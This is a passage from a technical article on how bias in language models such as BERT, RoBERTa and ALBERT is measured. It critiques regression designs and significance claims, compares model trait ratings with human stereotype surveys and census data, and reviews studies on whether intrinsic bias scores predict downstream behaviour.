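| ALBERT-large | 2.50 to 4.12 |
| The other five models | −0.19 to 1.70 |

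The gaps between female words and neo-pronouns are similar. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that ALBERT has a small to medium bias against neo-pronouns and that the other models mostly have small or no bias.

ALBERT-base's gaps mean that showing the trait multiplies the odds of a male word over a neo-pronoun by 1,600 to 5,000. But all nine gaps lie within 0.6 of their average, 7.9, so they look like an offset that hardly depends on whether the trait is about kindness or tidiness. With both words masked, ALBERT may give fragments and abbreviations such as "co" a fair probability, then a much lower one once an adjective makes it clear that the sentence needs a subject like "he". If the gap stayed near 8 when a tester replaced the traits with adjectives unrelated to character, such as "wooden", it would not be about personality.

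The mild results for the other models are uncertain for a different reason. *R*² depends on how evenly the sentences divide between the groups. If a share *p* of them contain neo-pronouns, then:

$$R^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{p(1-p)\,d^2+s^2}$$

With five neo-pronouns and 94 male words, the neo-pronouns make up about 5% of the words (*p* ≈ 0.05). For the same scatter, the gap between the two groups must be about 2.3 times as large as in an even split to reach the same *R*². The results for BERT-large fit this. Its gap of 1.46 between male words and neo-pronouns for empathy falls in a lower band of *R*² than its gap of 0.99 between male and female words.

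Generative models have trouble with neo-pronouns too. *MISGENDERED* (2023) told models which pronouns a person uses and then had them fill in the right form. Without examples, three models chose the right form for neo-pronouns only 6.7% to 16.5% of the time. With two examples, the range rose to 30.4%–51.6%. The paper suggests that the models do poorly because neo-pronouns are too rare in the training text, and the quick improvement fits that explanation.

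Shrestha and colleagues extended their test to one generative model, Llama 3.1-8B. They replaced the association score with the model's loss on the whole sentence, which is higher when the model assigns the sentence a lower probability. The losses for male and female sentences differed by at most 0.09, which they count as no bias. Sentences with neo-pronouns had losses 1.39 to 1.71 higher, with an *R*² of 0.15 to 0.26, which they count as medium to large bias.

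However, a rare pronoun raises the loss of any sentence, including "ze is here", and the score doesn't subtract this baseline. The result shows that Llama assigns neo-pronouns a low probability, but it can't show that Llama associates them less closely with good character.

### When the gap differs between templates

The regression allows each template its own average score but assumes the gap between the sexes is the same in all of them. That assumption is badly wrong for BERT-large, where the empathy gap was 2.49 in the two templates without the word "personality" and 0.07 in the four with it.

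Statisticians call $u_k$ a *random intercept*. To let the gap itself vary, the regression needs a *random slope*, $w_k$, for each template:

$$a_i=\beta_0+(\beta_1+w_k)\,m_i+u_k+v_t+e_i$$

Without $w_k$, the regression treats every sentence as independent evidence about a single gap. BERT-large's empathy test used roughly 17,500 sentences. If they were independent, the published *R*² would imply a gap about 24 standard errors from zero.

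Now take the six templates as the sample. Their gaps are 2.49, 2.49, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.07, if we give each template the average for its kind. The mean is 0.88 and the standard deviation is 1.25, so:

$$t=\frac{0.88}{1.25/\sqrt{6}}=1.7$$

With six templates there are 5 degrees of freedom, so *t* has to exceed 2.57 for significance at the 5% level. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.43 to 2.19, so the evidence, which had looked overwhelming, no longer rules out a gap of zero.

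By the same calculation, only two of the nine dimensions reach significance, extroversion (*t* = 2.8) and conscientiousness (*t* = 3.7). Even these values are probably too high, because templates of the same kind surely differ somewhat, which would widen the spread and lower *t*.

Clark raised this problem in the psychology of language in 1973, arguing that words and sentences have quirks just as human participants do, so a result has to hold for new sentences as well as new people. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, later simulated tests that allow for variation among participants only or among materials only. In extreme cases, these tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

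Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, illustrate the point with cat food. Suppose seven cats try two recipes over 28 days, which gives 56 measured meals. A cat that prefers one recipe will prefer it at meal after meal, so measuring more meals from the same seven cats adds little evidence about cats in general. The analysis has to allow for differences in which recipe each cat prefers (a slope), not only in how much each cat eats overall (an intercept).

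They then simulated experiments in which condition had no effect on average, but its effect varied across people and items. When each item appeared in both conditions, as each template does in a trait test, regressions with intercepts alone found a significant effect 44% of the time with 12 items and 50% with 24. Regressions with slopes found one about 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

These rates don't carry over directly to trait tests because, as *Overly simple random effects structure in LMMs inflate Type I error* points out, the size of the problem differs between datasets. It depends on how much the slopes vary, and for BERT-large they clearly vary a lot.

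By the rules that Barr and colleagues set out, a trait test would need this formula:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{score}\sim\text{gender}&+(1+\text{gender}\mid\text{template})+(1+\text{gender}\mid\text{trait word})\\&+(1\mid\text{group word})\end{aligned}$$

The last term accounts for each group word appearing in many sentences. It has no slope because a word like "father" is always male. For BERT-large, this term matters less than the slope for templates. Even if all the scatter in the empathy scores came from differences between group words, the gap would be about 2.6 standard errors from zero with 94 pairs, but only about 0.7 with the short list of seven.

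The slope for trait words matters when a tester wants to generalize to other words. In Limisiewicz and Mareček's test, BERT's gap averaged 0.35 across the 104 nouns, with a standard deviation between nouns of about 0.62 by the paper's own formula. If the gaps were normally distributed, more than a quarter of the nouns would lean female. Limisiewicz and Mareček warn that an average can hide strong biases in single words. Across their three models, "housekeeper" averaged −2.01 and "carpenter" 0.87. Still, with so many nouns, the mean is 5.8 standard errors from zero even when the nouns are the sampled unit, so a large sample of items can support a general claim that six templates can't.

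Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) accept that using only random intercepts can produce more false positives, but they warn that including every possible random effect reduces the chance of detecting real effects. The software may also fail to fit the fuller formula, and six templates give only a rough estimate of how much the slopes vary. If the slopes vary as much as they appear to for empathy, a tester would need about 18 templates for an 80% chance of detecting a mean gap of 0.88.

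A tester with only six templates can instead report the two kinds separately, as 2.49 and 0.07. This describes the data better than any single number, without generalizing to other templates.

More recent work on generative models does some of this. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) uses a random effect for each prompt because the same prompts recur in six languages. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests whether 24 models refuse the same request more often for some nationalities than for others, adds a slope for each model so that models can respond differently. Gan and colleagues found that audits ranked 20.6% of model pairs in the wrong order when they put all 200 questions into one template, compared with 4.8% when they spread the questions over many templates.

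### "No bias" in CrowS-Pairs

Shrestha and colleagues also applied their method to CrowS-Pairs and concluded that RoBERTa-large has no bias in any of the nine categories. This contradicts Nangia and colleagues, who found a preference for stereotypes in all nine.

The regression compares the scores of the more stereotyped sentences with those of the less stereotyped ones:

$$\text{score}\sim\text{stereotype}+(1\mid\text{length group})$$

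The length group is short, medium or long. No term records which two sentences belong together. Four invented pairs show why this matters:

| Pair | More stereotyped | Less stereotyped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20.0 | −20.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −35.0 | −35.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −50.0 | −50.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −65.0 | −65.6 | 0.6 |

The model prefers the stereotype in all four pairs, by nearly the same amount. A test of the four differences gives *t* = 14.7. If we ignore the pairing and compare the two columns, *t* falls to 0.04, because the scores within each column have a standard deviation of about 19. Grouping sentences by length would remove part of this spread, but sentences of equal length still differ greatly in how predictable their words are.

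The published results look like this example on a larger scale. The fourth column is calculated from the two before it and shows how far each percentage is above the 50% that a model with no preference would average.

| Category | Pairs | Stereotype preferred | Standard errors above 50% | Mean difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 516 | 64.15% | 6.4 | 0.59 |
| Gender | 262 | 58.78% | 2.8 | 0.11 |
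| Social class and occupation | 172 | 66.86% | 4.4 | 0.66 |
| Nationality | 159 | 66.67% | 4.2 | 1.14 |
| Religion | 105 | 73.33% | 4.8 | 1.04 |
| Age | 87 | 72.41% | 4.2 | 1.23 |
| Sexual orientation | 84 | 64.29% | 2.6 | 0.88 |
| Physical appearance | 63 | 73.02% | 3.7 | 1.34 |
| Disability | 60 | 70.00% | 3.1 | 1.41 |

For race, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/516}$, or 2.2 percentage points, so 64.15% is 6.4 standard errors above 50%. A deviation this large would occur by chance less than once in a billion tries. Some pairs repeat similar stereotypes and so aren't fully independent, but even if the 516 pairs were equivalent to only 129 independent ones, 64.15% would still be 3.2 standard errors above 50%. Each of the nine percentages differs significantly from 50% on its own, and eight still do after a standard correction for making nine comparisons.

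The mean differences are also all positive. For race, a difference of 0.59 means that the product of the word probabilities is typically about 1.8 times as high for the more stereotyped sentence. In an unweighted comparison of two sets of 516 sentences, this difference would not be significant if the standard deviation were above about 4.8. Differences between sentence topics could easily produce that much spread.

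Shrestha and colleagues rightly object that the original percentage counts a tiny preference as much as a large one. A regression with a term for each pair, or a test of the differences within pairs, would account for the size of the preference while keeping the pairing. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) tests the differences within pairs, so each item serves as its own control. Testers who prefer percentages can give an interval for them, as *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) does for CrowS-Pairs with the Wilson score method. For the 64.15% on race, that method gives a range from 59.9% to 68.2%.

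The regression for traits leaves out variation in the effect itself, such as gaps that differ between templates, and so produces too many significant results. The one for CrowS-Pairs hides real effects because it leaves out variation that both conditions share, such as how predictable a pair's common words are. Barr and colleagues describe both errors.

### Reading the verdicts

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with a gap of zero, but they may be equally compatible with a large gap. The six-template interval for empathy, from −0.43 to 2.19, includes both no bias and a ninefold change in the odds, so it leaves undecided whether the model is biased on that trait.

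A test with more sentence pairs can detect a smaller bias. With the 60 disability pairs in CrowS-Pairs, a model would have to prefer the stereotype about 68% of the time for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. With the 516 race pairs, 56% would be enough. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports such limits for its tests of generative models. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs of inputs and a strict correction for multiple tests, the smallest difference they could reliably detect was about 4 to 5 percentage points, so they would usually have missed a real difference of two points.

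To show that a model is unbiased, a tester has to decide beforehand which gaps are too small to matter, then check that the whole interval falls within that range. If the limit were 0.2 in either direction, an interval from −0.1 to 0.15 would support the claim. Shrestha and colleagues already calculate intervals for *R*², so they could require the upper end to be below 0.01. But they describe resampling the data as a whole, not drawing new templates, so the intervals may be too narrow for claims about other wordings.

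Even a precise score near zero applies only to the kind of question the tester asked. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested ten generative models with two kinds of question. In the paper's example, one asks whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, and the other asks whether it should hire Mary or James. Preferences were scored from −1 to 1, with 0 for equal treatment. In one set of scenarios, Llama 3.1 70B scored about 0 when asked about one person at a time, but 0.77 in favour of women when it had to choose between two people. A tester who used only the first kind of question would have found equal treatment and missed this preference.

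A significant result can show that a difference exists but not what causes it. Pikuliak and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to associate the word "always" with men. It would prefer "Men are always …" to "Women are always …" whatever came next, and enough sentences of that form would produce a highly significant result without any stereotype. More data would only make the result more significant, so testers need control sentences to rule out such associations.

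The largest gap in the seven-model table, RoBERTa-large's −1.08 for serenity, may be an example of this. It meets both parts of the rule, but the lean almost disappeared when Shrestha and colleagues added negative traits, so it may be an offset rather than a stereotype.

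## Comparing the model's ratings with people's

A significance test can show that a gap differs from zero, but whether the gap is a fault depends on what it should have been. Testers can use at least three standards: equal treatment, which requires a gap of zero; the stereotypes people report; and the measured difference between the groups.

On agreeableness, RoBERTa-large has a gap of −0.77 (toward women) and BERT-large has a gap of 0.61 (toward men). In *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes* (Hentschel, Heilman and Peus, 2019), 628 Americans described men, women or themselves, and raters of both sexes described women as more caring and sociable than men. Women also score higher than men on agreeableness questionnaires.

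| Gap for agreeableness | Equal treatment | Reported stereotype | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.77 (RoBERTa-large) | Biased | Repeats it | Right direction |
| 0.61 (BERT-large) | Biased | Reverses it | Wrong direction |
| 0 (imaginary model) | Unbiased | Lacks it | Misses it |

Agreement with people's stereotypes counts as a fault in the model, while agreement with measured differences between groups counts as accuracy, so a tester has to choose the standard before looking at the result. The choice should depend on how the model will be used. A historian of attitudes may want a model that reproduces stereotypes faithfully. An employer rating applicants should want equal treatment even where the average difference is real, because an average is a poor reason to rate a particular woman as kinder than a particular man.

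*Tears or Fears?*, a study of film preferences, reviews research in which the gender stereotypes people report often match measured differences. But in one of its examples, university students believed that men got better grades in a set of "masculine" subjects, when in fact women did.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, use the term *correlation* benchmarks for tests whose prompts don't settle whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. A *descriptive* benchmark has a factual answer, and a *normative* one rests on a stated value. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks, some with several parts, and classed 23 of the 40 parts as correlation tests. They consider such tests useful for finding things to investigate, but built none of their own. They point out that linking women with shopping may seem harmful, but a model needs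 to have learned the link to recognize the stereotype.

### The same models against equality and the census

Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, scored models on two standards at once. They masked the gendered word in sentences about occupations and averaged the probabilities of male and female words for each occupation. Their normative score is the percentage of occupations that the model splits roughly evenly, with 45% to 55% for each sex. Their descriptive score is the percentage that the model puts in the same category as national statistics do: mostly female, mostly male or balanced. These are the results for British occupations:

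| Model | Normative score | Descriptive score | Matches in mostly female jobs | Matches in mostly male jobs | Matches in balanced jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.05 | 35.33 | 33.02 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| BERT-large | 13.73 | 40.43 | 31.63 | 7.56 | 1.23 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.15 | 34.56 | 34.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.00 | 34.56 | 34.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

RoBERTa-large fails completely on equality but matches the census for about a third of occupations, nearly as many as BERT-base. Both sizes of RoBERTa have exactly the same number of matches, all in mostly female jobs. A program that answered "female" for every occupation would produce the same figures. This suggests that RoBERTa does not reflect the real distribution, although Touileb and colleagues read the higher descriptive scores as a sign that most models do to some extent.

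The scores use raw probabilities without correcting for the prior, so a general preference for female words would push every job's score toward female. A model can therefore agree with a standard on many items without having learned anything about those items.

### Asking people what society believes

Cao and colleagues made the most direct comparison with reported stereotypes. They recruited 247 people in the United States through Prolific, a survey platform, and paid each $2 to rate five groups on the 16 trait pairs of the ABC model. For each pair, participants moved a slider from 0 (say, "powerless") to 100 ("powerful"). The researchers asked how the group is "viewed by American society" and added that the participant's own opinion might differ. This wording makes it easier to report an unpleasant stereotype, although a few participants commented that they felt unqualified to speak for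 others.

The survey contained three checks. After rating the first group, participants had to name it. After rating the second, they had to recall one trait they had rated high and one they had rated low. The fifth group repeated an earlier one, and the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone whose two sets agreed less than 80%. Only 133 participants passed. Their answers gave 20 sets of ratings for each of 25 groups, including Mormons, veterans, teenagers and blind people. Over 96% of the sample was aged 40 or under.

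To compare these ratings with the models' scores, Cao and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of ratings and checks whether the model and the people put them in the same order:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

They also calculated a precision for each model's strongest associations. For each group, they took the three trait pairs the model rated furthest toward the right-hand word and the three it rated furthest toward the left-hand word, then counted how often the people's average rating fell on the same side of 50.

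| Score | Model | Correlation, 25 groups | Correlation, pilot groups removed | Precision of top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding test | RoBERTa | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.500 |
| Embedding test | BERT | 0.111 | 0.123 | 0.587 |
| Association score, original | RoBERTa | 0.169 | 0.142 | 0.620 |
| Association score, original | BERT | 0.094 | 0.071 | 0.533 |
| Association score, corrected for split words | RoBERTa | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.653 |
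| Association score, corrected for split words | BERT | 0.015 | −0.007 | 0.560 |
| Sensitivity test | RoBERTa | 0.199 | 0.174 | 0.653 |
| Sensitivity test | BERT | 0.116 | 0.093 | 0.613 |

The best correlation is 0.199, for RoBERTa with the sensitivity test (the score based on how far the last layer must change to make the trait the top prediction). Ignoring ties, the model and the people order about 60% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. Cao and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate, but on the scale they use, 0.10 to 0.19 is weak and 0.20 to 0.29 is moderate, so 0.199 falls between the two ranges.

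The precision of 0.653 should be compared with the 0.5 expected from random picks. A pick counts as correct if it falls on the correct side of 50, so it doesn't have to be one of the group's three leading stereotypes among the 16 candidates. If people rate a group above 50 on a share *p* of the pairs, random picks are right with probability *p* at one end and 1 − *p* at the other, which averages to 0.5. RoBERTa gets just under four of six picks right for each group, compared with three for guessing.

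For women, using RoBERTa and the sensitivity test, all three traits picked at one end matched people's ratings, but none of the three at the other end did. White raters, the largest group in the sample, rated women above 50 on 13 of the 16 trait pairs, so almost any choice of traits would have given a similar result.

### Choosing the wording that agrees best

These correlations come from templates that the researchers selected for agreement with people. Cao and colleagues listed variations such as "Why are [group] TRAIT?", "People think that [group] are TRAIT" and "[Group] are more likely to be TRAIT than others", which make 34 templates if we count every combination of words. They ran a pilot with four randomly chosen groups (Asian people, Black people, Hispanic people and immigrants) and five sets of human ratings for each group. For each model and score, they kept the one or two templates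 with the highest correlation. They kept no more than two to avoid fitting the pilot data too closely.

Even so, chance could easily have inflated the winning correlations. There are 595 ways to choose one or two templates from 34, and the pilot compared each choice with only 64 average ratings. If the 34 templates were unrelated to people's ratings and to one another, the best would reach a correlation of about 0.18 by luck. Real templates resemble one another, which lowers this figure, but choosing pairs raises it. The winning correlations in the pilot ranged from 0.12 to 0.28.

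The headline results include the four pilot groups. Without them, the best correlation falls from 0.199 to 0.174, so RoBERTa's scores still correlate with human stereotypes, but only weakly. The sensitivity test's lead over the corrected association score on RoBERTa shrinks from 0.024 to 0.001, which leaves little reason to prefer it for this model. On BERT, the embedding test, which uses no templates, has the highest correlation on the remaining groups, at 0.123, but it could not score four of the 25 groups because they never appeared in its Reddit data.

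The selected wordings also differed between the models. RoBERTa's ratings matched people's best with "That [group] is TRAIT", and BERT's mostly with "All [group] are TRAIT" and "[Group] should be TRAIT". Cao and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa's associations are closer to human judgements than BERT's. They compare each model at its best, which is fair in one sense, but a tester who used the same wording for both might get a different result. "Should be" is also an odd choice for measuring beliefs, because a society can hold that women should be warm whether or not it thinks they are.

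Selecting templates this way tests whether the model's ratings resemble people's under at least one wording. It doesn't measure how closely they resemble people's in general, or in the sentences that a later user will give the model.

### Single groups, different raters and combined identities

The correlation varies widely between groups, which the overall figure does not show. For RoBERTa with the sensitivity test, it ranges from −0.083 for Mormons to 0.700 for elderly people. It is 0.200 for men and 0.083 for women. With only 16 trait pairs, a single group's correlation must reach about 0.36 to be distinguishable from chance. Four groups reach that level: elderly people, Hispanic people, Black people and Buddhists. Two of those four were in the pilot.

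The estimate of what society believes also depends on who answers. On the scale from powerless to powerful, white men rated women at 37.5 on average, white women at 48.1 and Black raters at 61.0. The overall correlation between the model's ratings and people's was 0.187 for white raters and 0.151 for Black raters. Some of these subgroups are tiny, and all 16 of the Black raters' averages for men are whole numbers, which suggests that they come from a single person. Cao and colleagues add that an average of 50 can mean either that everyone chose 50 or that half the raters chose 0 and half chose 100. They also point out that people asked about "men" may picture straight white men.

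They then used RoBERTa and the sensitivity test on combined identities, such as "Asian teenager". A combined group's scores correlated at 0.56 on average with those of whichever component it resembled more. Swapping the order ("teenage Asian person") changed the scores moderately, and the two versions correlated at 0.69. Age and political identity tended to dominate the combination, while race and nationality had less influence. This surprised the researchers because some sociologists expect race to dominate how people see themselves.

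A combined group can also have stereotypes that neither component has. To find these, Cao and colleagues looked for traits that scored higher for the combination than for either of its parts. Some results seemed plausible, such as "male doctors" as benevolent. But mechanics of almost every nationality came out as trustworthy and likable. "Mechanic" alone scored low on those traits, and adding any nationality raised the score to about average. The results therefore reflected the low score for "mechanic" rather than a stereotype about, say, Jamaican mechanics.

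The results for combinations of race and gender could be compared with an earlier human study by Ghavami and Peplau. Of the associations the method flagged, 83% matched the human results, and it found 65% of the associations that people had reported. Random guessing would have given 72% and 50%, respectively.

### The Big Five and self-reports

Shrestha and colleagues took measured differences between men and women from studies in which people answer personality questionnaires about themselves. They report that women usually score higher on agreeableness and lower on emotional stability, with little difference on the other three traits. They see some agreement with the models. RoBERTa-large matches this pattern on agreeableness, BERT-large matches it on emotional stability, and several models show at most small gaps on the other traits.

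A large survey allows a closer check. Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017), in *Personality traits across countries*, analysed the answers of 130,602 people in 22 countries to a 120-item questionnaire. They express sex differences as *d*, the difference between the averages in standard deviations. To put the models on the same scale, we can reverse the formula that links *R*² to the gap in two equally large groups:

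$$d=2\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}$$

The table uses data from the 25,000 Americans in the survey. Positive numbers mean higher scores for men or a link with men. The table gives a range where Shrestha and colleagues published only a range for *R*².

| Trait | Americans, self-reported | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extroversion | 0.01 | 0.20 to 0.35 | −0.68 |
| Agreeableness | −0.60 | 0.20 to 0.35 | −0.63 to −0.51 |
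| Conscientiousness | −0.12 | 0.20 to 0.35 | −0.63 to −0.51 |
| Emotional stability | 0.42 | 0.41 | −0.14 |
| Openness | −0.18 | 0.19 | −0.50 to −0.35 |

The two matches that Shrestha and colleagues point out look very close here. They describe BERT-large's gap for emotional stability as small and the human gap as medium, but the two labels may describe gaps of similar size. Psychologists commonly call a *d* of 0.5 medium, and it corresponds to an *R*² of about 0.06, which counts as small on the scale used for the models.

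The other rows make the matches much less convincing. BERT-large leans toward men on all five traits and RoBERTa-large toward women on all five, so each was likely to match people's ratings on at least one trait. RoBERTa-large's largest gap is for extroversion, where American men and women hardly differ.

Correlating a model's five gaps with the five human differences removes any overall lean. For the seven models, the correlations run from −0.76 (DistilBERT) to 0.68 (BERT-large and RoBERTa-large). None is significant, since with five traits a correlation has to exceed 0.88 in either direction. The two large models follow the human pattern equally well, although they lean in opposite directions overall. In both, emotional stability is the trait furthest toward men.

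### Why self-reports and word associations differ

Even a perfect match would be hard to interpret, because the standard deviations in the table measure different things. The spread among people comes from individuals who are more or less agreeable than others of their sex, while the spread in a model comes from differences between sentences and between group words. Dropping "sistren" and "seamster" from the word list could therefore change a model's *d* without any change in how men and women differ.

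The averages also come from different sources. People answering a questionnaire describe their own habits, while a language model learns from what writers chose to mention, often about someone else. Writers may leave out what they take for granted.

People's descriptions of themselves also differ from their beliefs about their group. Hentschel and colleagues found that women rated themselves as less assertive and less competent as leaders than they rated women in general. Men rated themselves as more caring and sociable than they rated men in general. So a model that matched people's ratings of men in general would not match men's ratings of themselves.

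Snefjella, Schmidtke and Kuperman (2018), in *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, studied a stereotype that self-reports do not support. Canadians and Americans both believe that Canadians are more agreeable and less neurotic than Americans, yet their self-reports show no reliable difference. The researchers used 40 million tweets to find the 120 words and emojis most typical of each country. They then asked people who did not know which country the words and emojis came from to judge the personality of someone who used them. The personality profiles closely resembled the national stereotypes.

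This suggests that text can carry a stereotype without any matching difference in how people describe themselves, and a model trained on text could learn it. The parallel is loose because Snefjella and colleagues studied words written by each group, whereas a trait-rating test measures words used about a group. They also stress that they can't say whether the language causes the stereotypes. Still, their result is a reason to compare trait ratings with reported stereotypes first, and to treat agreement with self-reports as a separate finding.

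### What a stereotype is about, and which way it points

People can hold equally favourable stereotypes of two groups but associate the groups with different traits. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, give the example of nurses and doctors. Americans rate both as similarly warm and similarly competent on numerical scales, but when asked to list characteristics freely, they mostly give warmth words for nurses and competence words for doctors. *Direction* is where a stereotype falls between, say, cold and warm. *Representativeness* is how much of the stereotype concerns warmth, whether the group is seen as warm or cold.

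They looked for this distinction in GPT-3.5 Turbo and in SBERT, a relative of BERT that turns whole sentences into vectors. They asked GPT-3.5 for 50 characteristics of each group, across 87 categories of groups, and used dictionaries to identify which of the words concerned warmth or competence. Direction accounted for only 3% to 6% of the variation in representativeness. For example, GPT-3.5's words for Christians and Hindus were about equally warm in direction, but many more of the words for Christians concerned warmth.

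Both properties also correlated with human stereotypes, at 0.35 to 0.50 for GPT-3.5 and 0.12 to 0.39 for SBERT. These correlations are probably not comparable with the 0.199 for RoBERTa, because the method is so different. Nicolas and Caliskan asked GPT-3.5 what most Americans would think, so its answers show how well it can report stereotypes when asked. Direction alone, as measured from GPT-3.5's answers, explained 17% of the variation in people's overall attitudes to the groups. Adding representativeness, and letting the two interact, raised this to 32%.

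A trait-rating test misses representativeness if the tester only subtracts opposites, as Cao and colleagues do, because the subtraction removes whatever the two words share. The average of their association scores keeps it, as in this invented example:

| | kind | unkind | kind minus unkind | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Men | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

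Here the model links women more strongly with the whole subject of kindness, but an offset would also raise both scores for one sex. To tell the two apart, a tester can calculate the same average for an unrelated pair, such as "tidy" and "untidy", in the same template. If women's average is also 0.7 higher there, the result is not specific to kindness.

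## Whether the score predicts how a model behaves in use

For an employer who fine-tunes RoBERTa to sort job applications, a trait-rating score is useful only if it helps predict how the finished system treats applicants. Researchers have tested this link several times and found anything from no correlation to a strong one. Much of the disagreement depends on whether they compared groups within one model or compared several models.

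### From a word association to a decision

Filling a gap and classifying a text both start from the vectors that the model computes. Leaving out some details, the log odds in a gap-filling test are:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{he})}{P(\text{she})}=(w_{\text{he}}-w_{\text{she}})\cdot h$$

Here $h$ is the vector at the masked position, and $w_{\text{he}}$ and $w_{\text{she}}$ are the output layer's weights for the two words. A classifier that accepts or rejects applicants has a new output layer with its own weights, $v$:

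$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{reject})}=(v_{\text{accept}}-v_{\text{reject}})\cdot h'$$

The new weights start as random numbers, and fine-tuning sets them. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters that produce $h'$, the vector that represents the whole application.

Suppose $h'$ has only two numbers, one for gender (1 for a man, −1 for a woman) and one for experience. A man and a woman with the same experience have the vectors (1, 3) and (−1, 3). If fine-tuning gives gender a weight of 0 and experience a weight of 1, both applicants' log odds of acceptance are 3. If we instead fine-tune the same pretrained model on labelled examples from an employer who favoured men, the weights might be 0.5 and 1. The man then gets 3.5 and the woman 2.5, so his odds of acceptance are 2.7 times as high as hers.

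Pretraining can still affect the outcome, because it determines what information the vectors contain before fine-tuning begins. It probably matters most for words that rarely appear in the labelled examples.

A decision also has a cutoff. If the system selects everyone who scores above 0.5 for an interview, a difference between 0.90 and 0.80 doesn't affect the outcome, but a smaller difference between 0.52 and 0.48 determines who is selected.

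### Making word embeddings more and less biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the link on word embeddings, older models that give each word one fixed vector. They raised and lowered the embeddings' bias by removing up to 5% of the training text or by moving the finished vectors closer together or further apart. They then measured how close male and female words were to words for careers, maths, science, family and the arts.

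They built two kinds of system on these embeddings, one to work out whom a pronoun refers to and one to detect hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. For each, they compared its errors on different groups, such as tweets attacking men and tweets attacking women.

Across hundreds of trained models, the researchers found no correlation between the bias score and behavior in use that held in general. In the pronoun task, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec embeddings and absent with fastText embeddings. In English hate speech detection, the score's correlation with the share of hateful tweets caught was positive when they changed the bias by moving the vectors and negative when they changed it by removing text.

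Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, object that the two measurements often concerned different biases. One word list tested whether embeddings associate maths with men and the arts with women, while the pronoun task tested whether doctors are assumed to be men and secretaries women. When they repeated the experiment with words from each task's own data, the correlations were moderate to high for the pronoun task but still weak or absent for hate speech, so mismatched words explain part of the earlier result.

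When a bias score and a measure of behaviour are calculated from the same dataset, the shared sentences may produce part of the correlation between them. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a score that had correlated strongly with behaviour under these conditions. The correlation disappeared (*r*² = 0.025) when the score came from another dataset, although that dataset may have captured a different bias.

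### Comparing 19 language models

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) covered 19 models, including BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and generative models such as GPT-2. One of its scores was the association score with the trait masked, as in "The GROUP is MASK". The table shows how this score correlated with four measures of behaviour across the models. The first two measures used fine-tuned classifiers, and for the other two the models continued sentences from Wikipedia.

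| Behaviour | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagging comments as toxic | 0.26 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Wrongly flagging posts as hate speech | 0.10 | 0.73 | −0.38 |
| Writing toxic text | −0.28 | −0.34 | −0.53 |
| Writing positive or negative text | 0.54 | 0.30 | −0.58 |

Seven of the 12 correlations are negative, so models with larger differences between groups on the score tended to have smaller differences in behaviour. With 19 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 in either direction to be significant. The threshold is about 0.58 for the two writing tasks, because seven of the models were unsuited to them. The only positive correlation above its threshold is 0.73, for race and hate speech. StereoSet scores were no better at predicting stereotypes in the models' writing, with correlations from −0.32 to 0.10.

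As in the embedding studies, the choice of words explains some of this. Cao and colleagues recalculated a vector-based score with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words picked from one task's data. Eight of its nine correlations with the toxicity measures rose, one of them to 0.91, and the ninth stayed the same. The average rose from 0.11 to 0.39.

For each model, however, Cao and colleagues reduced the group scores to their variance, which measures how far apart the scores are but not which group scores worse. If a model associated one group with unpleasant words but wrongly flagged comments about a different group, the two results would still count as agreement.

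Measures of behaviour can be fragile too. When Cao and colleagues changed the setting that controls how random GPT-2's writing is, the share of negative text rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. A weak correlation between a bias score and behaviour may therefore reflect noise in either measurement.

Delobelle and colleagues found that existing bias scores for masked models did not correlate with unfair allocation in downstream tasks. They recommend testing for unfairness in the task itself, even when testers use several scores.

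### RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment closest to a trait-rating test. The experiment used the smaller RoBERTa and the association score of Kurita and colleagues, with occupations instead of traits.

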